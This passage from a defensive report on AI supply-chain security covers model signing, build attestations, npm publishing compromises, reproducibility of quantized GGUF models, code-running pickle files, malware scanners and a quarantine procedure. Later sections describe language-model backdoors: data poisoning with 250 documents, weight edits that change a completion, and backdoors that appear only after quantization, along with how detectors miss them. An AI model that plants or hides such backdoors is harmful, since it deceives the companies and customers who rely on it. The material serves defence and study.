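Most of this scheme is still a plan. OMS provides the first level, but its signing tool leaves information about a model's properties for later versions, and CoSAI describes signed provenance as a future feature. According to the paper, companies and suppliers will probably be at different levels for some time, so a system built for detailed records will sometimes have to fall back on a basic signature. If the fallback is careless, an attacker could exploit it by deleting the detailed record and leaving the signature. To prevent this, the company can decide in advance which evidence each supplier must provide and reject any release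 that comes with less.

A signature helps a producer show that it didn't publish an altered copy. If the signed original was defective, the same signature helps a customer prove where it came from. The paper is therefore wrong to suggest that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when a model fails.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in the NGC catalogue since March 2025, and it describes NGC as the first major model hub to offer signatures. Users can look for a "Signed" badge on a model's page, but the badge doesn't verify the copy on their own disk, so they still have to do that themselves.

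NVIDIA signs a model just before publishing it. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its release. A signature made at publication would cover the altered files and still verify, so the paper suggests signing both after training and at publication.

Other adopters are more tentative. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing checks. The signing tool's own listing still described it as alpha software in October 2025, six months after the project announced a stable version. HiddenLayer, a security firm that helped develop OMS, reported in 2025 that Google was still at the prototype stage.

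Python packages have a separate system of attestations, which Sigstore says PyPI adopted from it in November 2024. PyPI supports them but did not require them as of March 2026, since LiteLLM was still publishing without them when attackers first compromised it. Pip's hash-checking mode doesn't establish who signed a package either, so a company that wants to accept packages only from a particular publisher has to add its own check.

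Hugging Face can host an OMS signature because it is an ordinary file, and a user can verify it after downloading the model, but hosting a signature does not enforce it. In April 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues wrote in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that nothing on Hugging Face or Kaggle, another model-sharing site, indicated whether an upload matched what its creators had intended during training. Red Hat listed integration with Hugging Face among its hopes that same month. Hugging Face's checks may have changed since, so a company should find out what they cover now before it treats an upload there as verified.

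Even if a registry verifies every upload, someone who later breaks into the registry can replace both the files and the badge. The company can detect this by doing its own signature check after downloading the model and again just before loading it. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that performs the check on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines.

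## Linking the file that runs to the source it came from

The gateway library's project publishes its source code, so an engineer at the support assistant's company can read it. But the company runs a file that a release pipeline built, and neither the file's hash nor the supplier's signature shows which source code went into the build. A build system can supply this evidence by signing a record of the build. The quantized model usually comes without such a record, so anyone who doubts the copy has to repeat the conversion and compare the results.

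### What a build attestation records

npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, has supported build attestations since 2023. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) gave the reason: packages contain very little information about where they came from. An attestation identifies the artifact by its hash and adds several facts about the build:

- the source repository;
- the commit;
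- the branch that held the commit;
- the workflow, a file of instructions that the build system followed;
- the builder, the system that ran the workflow.

An attestation for TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, might list TanStack/router as the repository, release.yml on the main branch as the workflow, and a machine hosted by GitHub as the builder.

According to GitHub's *Details on npm provenance*, the software checks an attestation by first comparing the package's name and digest with those in the attestation. It then checks the signature, certificate and log entry as it would for a keyless signature.

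### The SLSA build levels

The record is only as reliable as the system that produced it, and SLSA grades build systems on this point.

| Level | What the build system has to do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | Produce a provenance record, which nobody has to sign | Anyone who can replace the file can forge the record |
| Build L2 | Run the build on a hosted platform that signs the record | Code inside one build may reach the signing credentials or affect another build |
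| Build L3 | Isolate the builds from each other and keep the signing credentials out of their reach | The platform may faithfully build malicious source code |

The difference between L2 and L3 mattered on 11 May 2026, when attackers published 84 malicious artifacts across 42 TanStack packages. The malware was a worm, a program that spreads by itself, and it went on to reach more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral AI. SLSA (2026) describes how the attack worked:

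1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. One of the project's workflows ran code from such proposals with the repository's own privileges.
2. That code planted malicious files in a cache, a store of downloaded packages that the release workflow also used.
3. The release workflow loaded the cache. The malicious code then read the workflow's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish to npm.

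The attestations on these packages were valid and gave the right repository, workflow and branch. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) quotes a security researcher who described them as Build L3 attestations, but SLSA says npm's built-in provenance only reaches L2. An L3 platform has to prevent one build from planting files in another's cache, and this attack depended on a build doing so. SLSA has an interest in defending its levels, but the sequence of events supports its account.

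L3 would not have fixed the careless workflow setting that let the attacker in, a problem outside SLSA's stated scope. Reaching L3 also takes some effort. On GitHub, developers have to call a shared workflow instead of writing their own, and their users then have to trust whoever controls the shared one.

Both workflow runs that published malicious TanStack packages ended in failure, because a test caught a problem after the stolen token was already in use. The maintainers could see that the runs had failed, but the attestations didn't show it. According to SLSA, an alert for packages published during failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes.

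### How trusted publishing works

The token in the TanStack attack was valuable because npm accepts it in place of a password. This is the mechanism behind trusted publishing, which npm has offered since July 2025:

1. A maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow file may publish a package.
2. When the workflow runs, the build service issues it a signed token that identifies the repository and workflow.
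3. The registry compares the token with the maintainer's setting.
4. If they match, the registry returns a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

According to Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding the recommendations for npm maintainers*, the main advantage is that the maintainer no longer has a long-lived token to steal. The first LiteLLM compromise came from such a token. npm also generates a build attestation automatically when a project publishes this way.

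The weakness of trusted publishing is that anyone who can get the registered workflow to run can publish the package. On 1 June 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of 32 Red Hat packages within 72 seconds (Infosecurity Magazine, *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets*). *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) explains that npm's setting accepted the workflow filename from any branch. The attacker could therefore publish from a throwaway branch without touching the protected main branch. Proulx found a branch called oidc-b67eedca in the record for one of the packages.

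npm had introduced a possible remedy ten days earlier. @IT's *「悪意あるnpmパッケージをインストールさせない」 GitHubが発表した2つの防止策* (2026) describes staged publishing, in which a new release waits in a queue until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. A maintainer can restrict trusted publishing to this queue, so that someone who controls only the repository can prepare a release but can't publish it. The feature is optional, and a company that installs the package has no say in whether the maintainer uses it.

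### Any source or the expected source

The simplest policy accepts a package if it has a valid attestation. This stops some attacks. In August 2026, a worm spread from keyv, a popular caching library, to packages from many other maintainers. Endor Labs' *npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500m weekly downloads* counted 1,136 malicious versions across 384 packages. The attackers typically published the later versions with stolen tokens and without provenance, so the policy would have rejected most of them.

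An attacker can get around this policy by building the malicious package in their own repository, so the company has to name the source it expects, as it does with a model's signer. For the gateway library, it could require the project's own repository, release workflow and main branch. It should match the full repository name exactly, since the October attack on LiteLLM involved a lookalike source repository. Requiring the main branch for Red Hat's packages would have blocked those from the throwaway branch. The TanStack packages would still have passed, because their attestations contained only what a careful user would expect.

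### GHAPPIER

In September 2026, an attacker got past even the stricter policy without breaking into the build system. The target was @dforge-core/dforge-mcp, an npm package that contains a tool server for AI models. The security firm CloudSEK found that someone had used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The attacker could already push commits directly to the main branch. CloudSEK suspects that malware on a developer's machine had made this possible but couldn't confirm it. The attacker changed three lines so that every push to the main branch started the release workflow, then fourteen minutes later rewrote the workflow so that it could publish unattended. Their first release, version 0.2.20, failed and broke the package's installation. The next, 0.2.21, contained a malware loader that CloudSEK calls GHAPPIER and stayed the latest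 version for 35 minutes and 38 seconds.

GHAPPIER was a single line in a 99-kilobyte file. When a user started the tool server, the line fetched more code in stages and eventually gave the attacker a remote shell, which let them run commands on the user's computer. Installing the package without starting the server did no harm, so a company that watched for suspicious behaviour only during installation would not have detected the attack.

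The package came through trusted publishing with a valid attestation, which accurately listed the project's real repository and the attacker's commit. Anyone who could push code to this project could also publish it, and CloudSEK found no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in GitHub or npm. Only the commit in the attestation was unfamiliar, but every new release has a new commit, so a user would have had to read the code to notice anything wrong.

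keyv's first malicious versions followed the same pattern a month earlier. A commentary, SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*, describes how someone took over the GitHub account behind the library, pushed malicious code to the main branch and released it with valid provenance.

SLSA's newer Source Track addresses part of this problem by recording how each commit entered the repository, including who was involved and whether the project's review rules were met. A company could reject a release whose commits nobody had reviewed. This rule would suit a large project, but a small tool server may have only one maintainer, and the rule would then reject all of its legitimate releases too.

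The problem also outlasted the short exposure for anyone who had pinned version 0.2.21. When CloudSEK published its report on 20 September, neither the maintainer nor two major vulnerability databases had issued a warning. CloudSEK advised users to pin 0.2.22 and to treat any lockfile containing 0.2.21 as a sign of compromise.

### When a repository's name changes hands

A GitHub repository's full name includes its owner's name, as in TanStack/router. If the maintainer renames, moves or deletes the repository, the old name may become free for someone else to register. GitHub also assigns each repository a permanent number and includes it in the tokens for trusted publishing, but npm compared only the names. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that Bloom Security researchers found more than 1,500 packages exposed to this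 flaw.

An attacker would have registered the abandoned name, added a workflow file with the expected filename and run it. npm would then have issued a credential to publish the package. Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package. GitHub retires the names of some popular repositories when their owner's account disappears, but Bloom counted only packages whose old names were available.

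The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds that the attack worked only if the registered repository had never published a version of the package. The maintainers had probably set up trusted publishing, then either kept publishing by another method or stopped releasing new versions. That may be why the exposed packages averaged only several hundred downloads a month.

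GitHub already knew that a new owner of a recycled repository name could inherit the old owner's access. For that reason, it announced in April 2026 that it would add permanent numbers to the identity that workflows use to log in to cloud services (GitHub, 2026). Adebayo (2026) writes in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* that Bloom reported the npm flaw on 6 June and GitHub announced a fix almost four months later, on 2 October. A new setting now expires after 48 hours unless the project uses it to publish, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. According to Help Net Security, GitHub hasn't said whether this also covers settings that projects had used before the change. Bloom doesn't know whether anyone exploited the flaw, and it says npm's trusted publishing from GitLab, a rival code host, has the same weakness.

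A company that checks for the expected repository is at risk if its list is outdated. A hijacked release would have carried a valid attestation with the abandoned name, which the attacker now owned. A policy that listed the project's current name would have rejected the release, but one that still listed the old name would have accepted it. The company can also record the permanent number, where the attestation includes it, and investigate whenever a project moves.

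The installer has to make this comparison automatically. Bloom estimates from its customers' data that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine. Usually nobody reviews the package or its maintainer first.

### Why signed weights don't vouch for a quantized copy

The support assistant's quantized model raises the same question about its source, but a build attestation is unlikely to answer it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, describe the conversion as a function:

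Q = T(W, recipe, calibration data, other files; environment)

T is the conversion from the full-precision model, W, to the quantized copy, Q. The recipe sets the precision for each part of the model. The calibration data are statistics from running the model on sample text, and they indicate which weights matter most. The other files include the tokenizer and prompt template. The environment covers the version of the quantizing program, the compiler that built it, the processor type and the arithmetic settings.

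The laboratory's signature on the original file, W, doesn't cover the converted copy, Q, and nobody can calculate the hash of Q from the hash of W. A signature from the account that made Q shows only who published it. A dishonest converter could just as easily sign a copy with a backdoor and falsely name W as its source.

To check that Q came from W without relying on the converter, someone has to repeat the conversion from W and see whether the result matches Q.

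### How the environment changes the weights

Someone who honestly repeats the conversion can still get different bytes. Many quantized models use GGUF, a file format associated with llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. In many GGUF formats, the quantizing program divides the weights into small blocks, chooses a scale for each block, and stores each weight as a small whole number called a code. Software running the model multiplies each code by its block's scale to get an approximate weight.

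Dividing a weight of 0.131 by a scale of 0.0200 gives 6.55, which rounds to a code of 7. Dividing it by a scale of 0.0202 gives about 6.49, which rounds to 6. These two scales differ by more than real ones usually would, but they show how a small change in the scale can alter a stored weight.

The program searches for the scale that causes the least error, and when two candidates are almost tied, rounding can determine which one it picks. Some builds calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Whether a build uses the first approach, called floating-point contraction, depends on the compiler and processor.

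Liu and Tsai converted the same weights on an Arm computer and an x86 computer, the two common processor families. With the default settings, three of the four formats differed between the computers. With contraction turned off, all four matched. Turning it off had no measurable effect on quality in their test of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with contraction off and 10.744 with the default. In September 2026, a proposal to turn contraction off in llama.cpp was still waiting for approval.

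### The independent verifiability rate

Liu and Tsai also examined what publishers disclose. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, removed two that had no weight files, and chose one representative file from each of the others. Their measure is the independent verifiability rate:

IVR = files that an outsider can rebuild bit for bit ÷ files evaluated

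To pass, a repository had to provide the source weights and calibration data, and record the quantizer's version and the build environment. None of the 198 repositories passed, and the missing build environment alone was enough to fail them all. GGUF has no field for it, and none of the model cards (the pages that describe each model) gave the compiler, processor type and contraction setting for the build. Nineteen cards did give the llama.cpp version.

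The other inputs were easier to find. An outsider could get both the source weights and any calibration data for 148 repositories, counting weights found in the repository of the model the publisher started from. The number falls to 111 if the publisher's own repository must contain a full-precision file.

The 0/198 result measures disclosure, and an outsider may still be able to rebuild a file by working out or guessing the missing settings. Liu and Tsai tried this with eight files from four of the repositories. They compared each tensor, one of the blocks of numbers that make up a model, with the published version. These are the results on x86:

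| Model | Format | Tensors that matched using the model card alone | Tensors that matched with the missing settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Q4_K_M | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Q4_K_M | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Q4_K_M | 341 of 441 | 441 of 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q4_K_M | 170 of 339 | 170 of 339 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Q8_0 | 299 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Q8_0 | 299 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
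| Qwen3.5-4B | Q8_0 | 393 of 441 | 441 of 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q8_0 | 339 of 339 | 339 of 339 |

With the missing settings added, the tensor data in seven of the eight files matched bit for bit, compared with one file using the card alone. On Arm, five of the eight matched. The comparison excluded the metadata, where the quantizing program writes local file paths.

One missing setting was contraction, which was already off in the x86 builds of the newer versions. The other was the exact recipe, since a card might list only the name of a standard recipe, such as "Q4_K_M", even though the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision. Liu and Tsai could read the actual choices from the published file. The one failure came from an older version of llama.cpp that adapts its code to the build machine's processor, and they never found the publisher's configuration.

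All four repositories belong to one publisher who discloses more than most, so the result of seven out of eight can't be generalized to all GGUF files. It does show that someone willing to guess the environment can check at least three of the 198 representative files. Nobody has measured how many of the others can be checked this way.

For the smallest model, Liu and Tsai recomputed the calibration statistics from the same sample text with the stated program version, but none of the 186 sets exactly matched the published ones. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, yet using the new statistics changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher who wants others to check a conversion therefore has to supply the calibration file and its hash.

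### Comparison with Debian

The developers of Debian, a widely used operating system, have spent years making its packages reproducible, so that anyone who builds the same source in a suitable environment gets the same bytes. Liu and Tsai report that about 96.9% of packages are currently reproducible in the bookworm version for 64-bit x86 computers.

This figure and 0/198 measure different things. Debian's test builds each package twice under deliberately varied conditions and compares the results. The GGUF survey checks whether a publisher recorded enough information for an outsider to rebuild a file. A fair comparison would need the share of GGUF conversions that produce the same bytes on different machines, which the paper tests for only a few models.

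Debian's mismatches were also easier to remove. Many came from timestamps, folder names and file order, which developers can standardise without changing what the program does. In a GGUF file, the differences are in the weights. But Debian also records the build environment in a separate file, and a converter could do the same. Liu and Tsai propose that converters sign a list of all the inputs to T, so that independent rebuilders can check the result and publish whether it matched.

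### Why a near match isn't enough

A company that accepts a rebuild differing from the published copy in only a few weights could miss tampering. Liu and Tsai found that in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, up to about two million small, randomly placed edits could pass their statistical test as ordinary variation between machines if the verifier didn't know the build environment.

A targeted attack needed far fewer changes. Small edits to the numbers for a single token, a piece of text that the model can produce, made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of the three prompts tested. None of the paper's statistics detected the edits, but an exact comparison would have caught them every time.

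Checking a random sample of the file doesn't solve the problem either. If an attacker changes m of the N blocks in a model and a verifier rebuilds k of them at random, the chance of finding a change is roughly 1 − e^(−km/N). A seven-billion-parameter model has about 27 million of the larger blocks Liu and Tsai use for this calculation. If the attacker changed 100 blocks, the verifier would need to rebuild about 810,000 for a 95% chance of finding a change.

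### What an exact rebuild can't detect

An exact match shows that Q came from the W that the verifier used, but that W may not be the laboratory's model. For GGUF, W is usually a full-precision file that the converter made from the laboratory's release. If the converter altered W before making Q, the rebuild would still match. To rule this out, the company would also have to repeat the conversion from the release to W. Liu and Tsai did this successfully for one repository, starting from the model developer's files.

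The support assistant's company could instead quantize the laboratory's signed weights itself. It would then not have to trust the unfamiliar account, but it would have to repeat the work for each new version of the model.

Neither approach helps if the source weights are malicious. Liu and Tsai point to an attack called Mind the Gap, in which someone prepares a full-precision model that becomes harmful only when quantized. They briefly tried to reproduce it on a small model but did not get a working attack. If such a model worked, an honest converter would produce the harmful copy, an independent rebuild would match it exactly, and the company would get the same result by quantizing the model itself.

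## Components from unknown suppliers

The company behind the support assistant knows nothing about the account that made the assistant's quantized model. It could quantize the laboratory's weights itself, but many useful components are available only from unknown suppliers. To use one, the company has to rely on its own checks and restrictions instead of trust in the supplier.

### What "unknown" means

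A company's trust in a supplier usually rests on three things, and an unknown supplier lacks at least one of them:

- a verified identity, meaning that someone reliable has linked the account to a person or organisation;
- a track record of releases that other people have used and examined;
- accountability, such as a contract, a legal address or a reputation that the supplier would lose by abandoning the account.

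A policy should record whether an unknown supplier lacks a verified identity, a contract or a track record, because the remedies differ. An identity check may take minutes and a contract weeks, but a track record takes years. A strict policy would class a pseudonymous developer with ten years of good releases as unknown. That may be right for a library that handles payments but excessive for one that draws charts.

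A supplier can be unknown even if its model is signed, since anyone can sign a model. Hugging Face's verified badges also cause confusion. They confirm an organisation's identity but are not a security audit, as Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) note in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*.

A model from an unknown supplier can do harm in two ways. Loading the file may run the supplier's code, which could steal the company's API keys. The weights may also contain a backdoor, a behaviour trained into the model that stays hidden until a trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in the input. The company can prevent most of the code from running by choosing a safe file format, but this doesn't remove a backdoor, which is stored in the weights themselves.

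### Model files that run code

Python's pickle format stores objects as instructions that the loader follows to rebuild them. Some instructions import a function or call it with values from the file. Rebuilding complex objects in legitimate models requires these instructions, but an attacker can use them to run any command with the user's privileges.

Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, all with more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. A rule against pickle therefore affects well-known suppliers too.

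*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) compared the formats that five popular machine-learning frameworks recommend. The table below covers the main ones, plus safetensors and GGUF.

| Format | What happens on loading |
|---|---|
| Pickle, joblib, or a PyTorch file loaded without restrictions | The file can run any code, by design |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | The file can run code, by design |
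| PyTorch file in weights-only mode | A restricted loader accepts only tensors and simple values |
| Keras file in safe mode, or Skops | The loader rebuilds the whole model from a description and tries to block dangerous parts |
| ONNX | The file can use only a limited set of predefined operations |
| safetensors, GGUF | The loader reads numbers and descriptive data in a fixed layout |

A safetensors file starts with a list of the tensors' names, shapes and number types, and the rest is the numbers themselves. It contains no code for the loader to execute, although a bug in the loader could still let a malformed file do damage.

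Formats that rebuild a complete model are harder to secure. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops, each of which let a malicious model run code while loading. Both tools describe a model in JSON, a text format for data, to avoid the dangers of pickle. But the loader has to turn the description back into Python objects, and it could call functions its designers never meant to allow. In one case, Keras ignored the safe-mode setting for an older file type without warning the user.

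The developers have fixed all six flaws, but many people still install old versions. Google's security team told the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary".

People may trust Keras's safe mode too much because of its name. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. Their average comfort with a piece of Keras loading code was 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off and 7.8 with it on. The number worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8. The sample is small and came partly from social media, but the change is large.

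The paper concludes that no file format can guarantee safe loading. Its evidence is strongest for formats that store the whole model. A safetensors file contains only the weights, so the remaining risk lies in the code that uses them.

### Configuration files and custom code

If the company's inference library already supports a model's design, the supplier doesn't need to provide code. For an unusual design, the repository may include Python files that the configuration file points the library to. Users of Hugging Face's library allow this by enabling `trust_remote_code`. The supplier's code then runs with the user's full privileges, even if the weights are in the safetensors format.

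Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. They read several hundred developer discussions and found users who thought the setting that allows this code to run only let the library read metadata. None of the five model hubs in the study fully isolated custom code while a model was loading.

Configuration can also cause harm without running any Python. Arif and colleagues showed that someone can change what users see by editing the prompt template without touching the weights. A GGUF file can contain its own template, so a company that checks only the tensors would miss the change.

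### How many malicious models there are

Known malicious models make up a very small share of the models on public hubs. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports a scan of 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026, of which 105,000 came from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. The scan found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of the Hugging Face models scanned.

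One of the 41 opened a reverse shell, which gives an attacker remote control of the user's computer. It had been online for three days and had 108 downloads when the researchers detected it. Another collected information about the computer and sent it out. The paper describes only these two as real-world malware, so some of the other 39 may have been tests or demonstrations.

Two security companies that sell scanners publish larger numbers. JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) counts 495 malicious models on Hugging Face for 2025, a year in which the site gained 1.4 million new models. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many models JFrog scanned. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, after scans of 1.41 million repositories up to 1 April 2025. That is about 3.7 flagged models per hundred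 repositories, but a flagged model isn't necessarily malicious.

*Models Are Codes* (2024) reported 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700. The 2026 rate is three times as high, but the two studies used different tools and samples, so the difference doesn't establish a trend.

Ali and Case looked for harmful actions on the computer, such as opening a connection to an attacker. Their count therefore leaves out models whose only fault is a backdoor in the weights.

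### How well scanners work

Most scanners inspect a model file without loading it. They look for functions that are on a list of dangerous functions or missing from a list of permitted ones. Ali and Case ran four such scanners on their 41 malicious models, and Qin and colleagues ran three of the four on 706 harmless pickle-based models.

| Scanner | Malicious models detected | Harmless models flagged |
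|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 29% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | 56% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | 80% | 99.6% |
| ModelAudit | 93% | No figure |

Each scanner's false-alarm rate covers only the files it could read, about 70% of them for ModelScan. An alarm from Fickling provides almost no information, because it also flags nearly every harmless file. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the 706 models "unsafe", and Qin and colleagues counted all 21 as harmless.

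The detection rates come from an incomplete sample, because the 41 models include only what Ali and Case's own tool found.

Two newer tools did better in tests run by their own developers. Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, follows a pickle file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones and assesses their purpose. It detected all 92 malicious models in their benchmark and flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, runs the model and records its requests to the operating system. It had no false alarms on the test set from *PickleBall* (2025), a paper on loading pickle files safely. The malicious models it missed contained code that either never ran or did nothing harmful during the test.

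Even a very accurate scanner will mostly raise false alarms, because malicious models are so rare. Suppose a scanner catches every malicious model and flags 0.7% of the harmless ones. On Ali and Case's 105,000 Hugging Face models, it would flag the 41 malicious models and about 735 harmless ones, so only one alarm in 19 would be real. A hub would struggle to review every alarm, but a company choosing between a few models from strangers can reject any that the scanner flags.

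The opposite mistake is to rely on a clean scan result. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded eleven test files to Hugging Face, with its permission, several weeks after the flaws they had found became public. Of the seven malicious files, the site labelled four "unsafe" and two "safe", and gave one no final label because a scan never finished. It also labelled two of the four harmless files "unsafe". A "safe" label may mean only that no scanner raised an alarm, so a company should confirm that at least one scanner supports the file's format.

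### Backdoors in the weights

Planting a simple backdoor takes little data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The number stayed about the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones trained on far more text. More complex behaviour may need more poisoned data.

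This finding matters most for honest suppliers that train on public text, because an outsider could add 250 poisoned documents to that text. A dishonest supplier can use as much poisoned data as it wants, or edit the weights directly.

Backdoors are hard to detect because the person testing the model doesn't know the trigger. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner lets the suspect model generate text freely and searches for traces of a trigger the model may have memorised in training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The tested models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the method may miss triggers that depend on context.

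*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind that scanner on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt had anything to do with the backdoor. The test didn't include the full scanner, but it suggests that some backdoors leave few traces in unprompted text.

Other methods search for the trigger by prompting the model. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested two of these methods on six models. Feeding the model's answers back as new prompts revealed a trigger in 2.16% of attempts, while repeating the same prompts did so in 0.83%. On one of the six models, neither method found anything. On clean models, the first method produced 2 false alarms in 1,185 attempts and the second produced none in 1,200.

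A company with access to the weights can examine them directly. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) measures how fine-tuning changed a model and compares the changes with those in clean models. It flagged every backdoored model in the paper, but also two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. A correction removed both false alarms. An unknown supplier's training settings are often unknown too, and they could cause false alarms that no existing correction removes.

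Some detectors monitor a model while it is in use. *SpecGuard* (2026) builds on a common method for speeding up models, in which a small draft model proposes the next words and the main model accepts or rejects them. A trigger that changes the main model's behaviour makes it reject more of these proposals. In the main experiments, at most 0.3% of triggered queries looked normal. False alarms came mostly from short answers. The method is much weaker if the draft model has learned the same backdoor, so the company should get the two models from different suppliers.

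A busy service can also produce many false alarms. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested its detector on models that generate text by filling in blanks, and found false-alarm rates of 5.2% to 7.6% when the model was clean. If those rates held for the support assistant, a thousand ordinary questions would trigger about 52 to 76 false alarms.

The researchers in these studies planted the backdoors themselves, so they could tell whether a detector had succeeded. A company testing a model from an unknown supplier can't check its results this way. If it finds no backdoor, the model may be clean, or it may have a backdoor whose trigger the company didn't try.

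### A quarantine procedure

No single check covers both malicious code and backdoors, so the company has to combine several. For a model from an unknown supplier, it can take these steps in order:

1. Refuse unsafe formats. The company allows only formats such as safetensors, GGUF and ONNX in production, and leaves custom code turned off. If a model exists only as a pickle file, nobody loads it before the conversion in step 3. This rule doesn't detect backdoors, harmful templates or files that exploit a bug in the loader.

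2. Scan every file, including configuration and any Python code. The company rejects a model that a scanner flags, and treats a missing or "unsupported" result as no scan at all. Speed is rarely an obstacle, since ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model. Scanners can still miss malicious code, as their detection rates show, and most of them don't look for backdoors.

3. Convert pickle files in isolation. An engineer loads the file on a disposable virtual machine that has no credentials or network connection, saves the weights as safetensors, and deletes the machine. Malicious code can then run, but it has nothing to steal and nowhere to send data unless it can break out of the virtual machine. It could also alter the weights as the machine saves them. Conversion preserves any backdoor that was already there.

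4. Test the converted model's behaviour. For the support assistant, the company can put the same questions to the quantized copy and the laboratory's original, then investigate differences that seem too large for quantization to explain. It should include unusual wording and other languages, and run a backdoor detector if one suits the model. These tests can't cover every trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has 2.5 billion two-word combinations.

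5. Run the model without credentials or outbound network access. Its machine answers requests from the gateway but can't open connections of its own, and the API keys stay on the gateway's machine. This limits what any code that passed the earlier steps can do. It doesn't stop a backdoored model from misleading a customer, or from causing harm through other software that acts on its answers.

6. Record the hash of what was tested. The company hashes the weights, configuration, tokenizer and template before testing begins, approves those hashes if the model passes, and lets production load only matching files. It should also note the version of the inference library, because a different version may handle the same files differently. The hash can't reveal anything that the tests missed.

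According to HiddenLayer, the last step is necessary because a scan shows what a model contains at one moment, while a signature can show that the model in production is the one that was scanned. For an unsigned model, the company's own hash serves the same purpose. The company has to repeat the procedure for each new version the supplier releases.

Restricted loaders will refuse some harmless models. PickleBall's loader permits only the functions a type of model should need, and Qin and colleagues report that it refused 51 of 252 harmless models. Most of the 51 were from YOLO, a popular family of models for finding objects in images. A company that needs a refused model can convert it in isolation or choose another, which is safer than turning off the restrictions in production.

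### Small open-source authors

A ban on unknown suppliers would shut out many small open-source authors. A new author can't build a track record if nobody may use their work, and companies would depend even more on a few large suppliers. Unknown suppliers also do useful work that laboratories often leave to others, such as making quantized copies of models for cheap hardware.

For some uses, isolation can replace reputation. A company usually wants to know a supplier's reputation because the component could misuse its access to data, keys or customers. If the company can remove that access and the component still works, the supplier's identity matters much less. How far this goes depends on the job:

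| Component from an unknown author | Can isolation replace reputation? |
|---|---|
| A model that sorts old support tickets by topic | Mostly, if staff check a sample of the results |
| A model that drafts replies for staff to approve | Largely, though a reviewer may miss a subtle error |
| A model that answers customers directly | Only in part, because a backdoor could still affect the answers |
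| A gateway library | No, because it needs the API keys and a network connection to work |

Quarantining a model may take one of the company's engineers several days, so a small author's work has to be useful enough to justify the effort. This still puts newcomers at a disadvantage, but they can get their work accepted, which a ban would prevent.

Unknown suppliers can make the checks easier without revealing who they are. They can publish weights in safetensors, avoid custom code where an existing library supports the design, and name the exact model they started from. Suppliers who publish quantized copies can also provide the list of inputs that Liu and Tsai propose. For a gateway library, the company would have to read the code itself or choose a supplier it already has reason to trust.

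## Turning evidence into tiers and permissions

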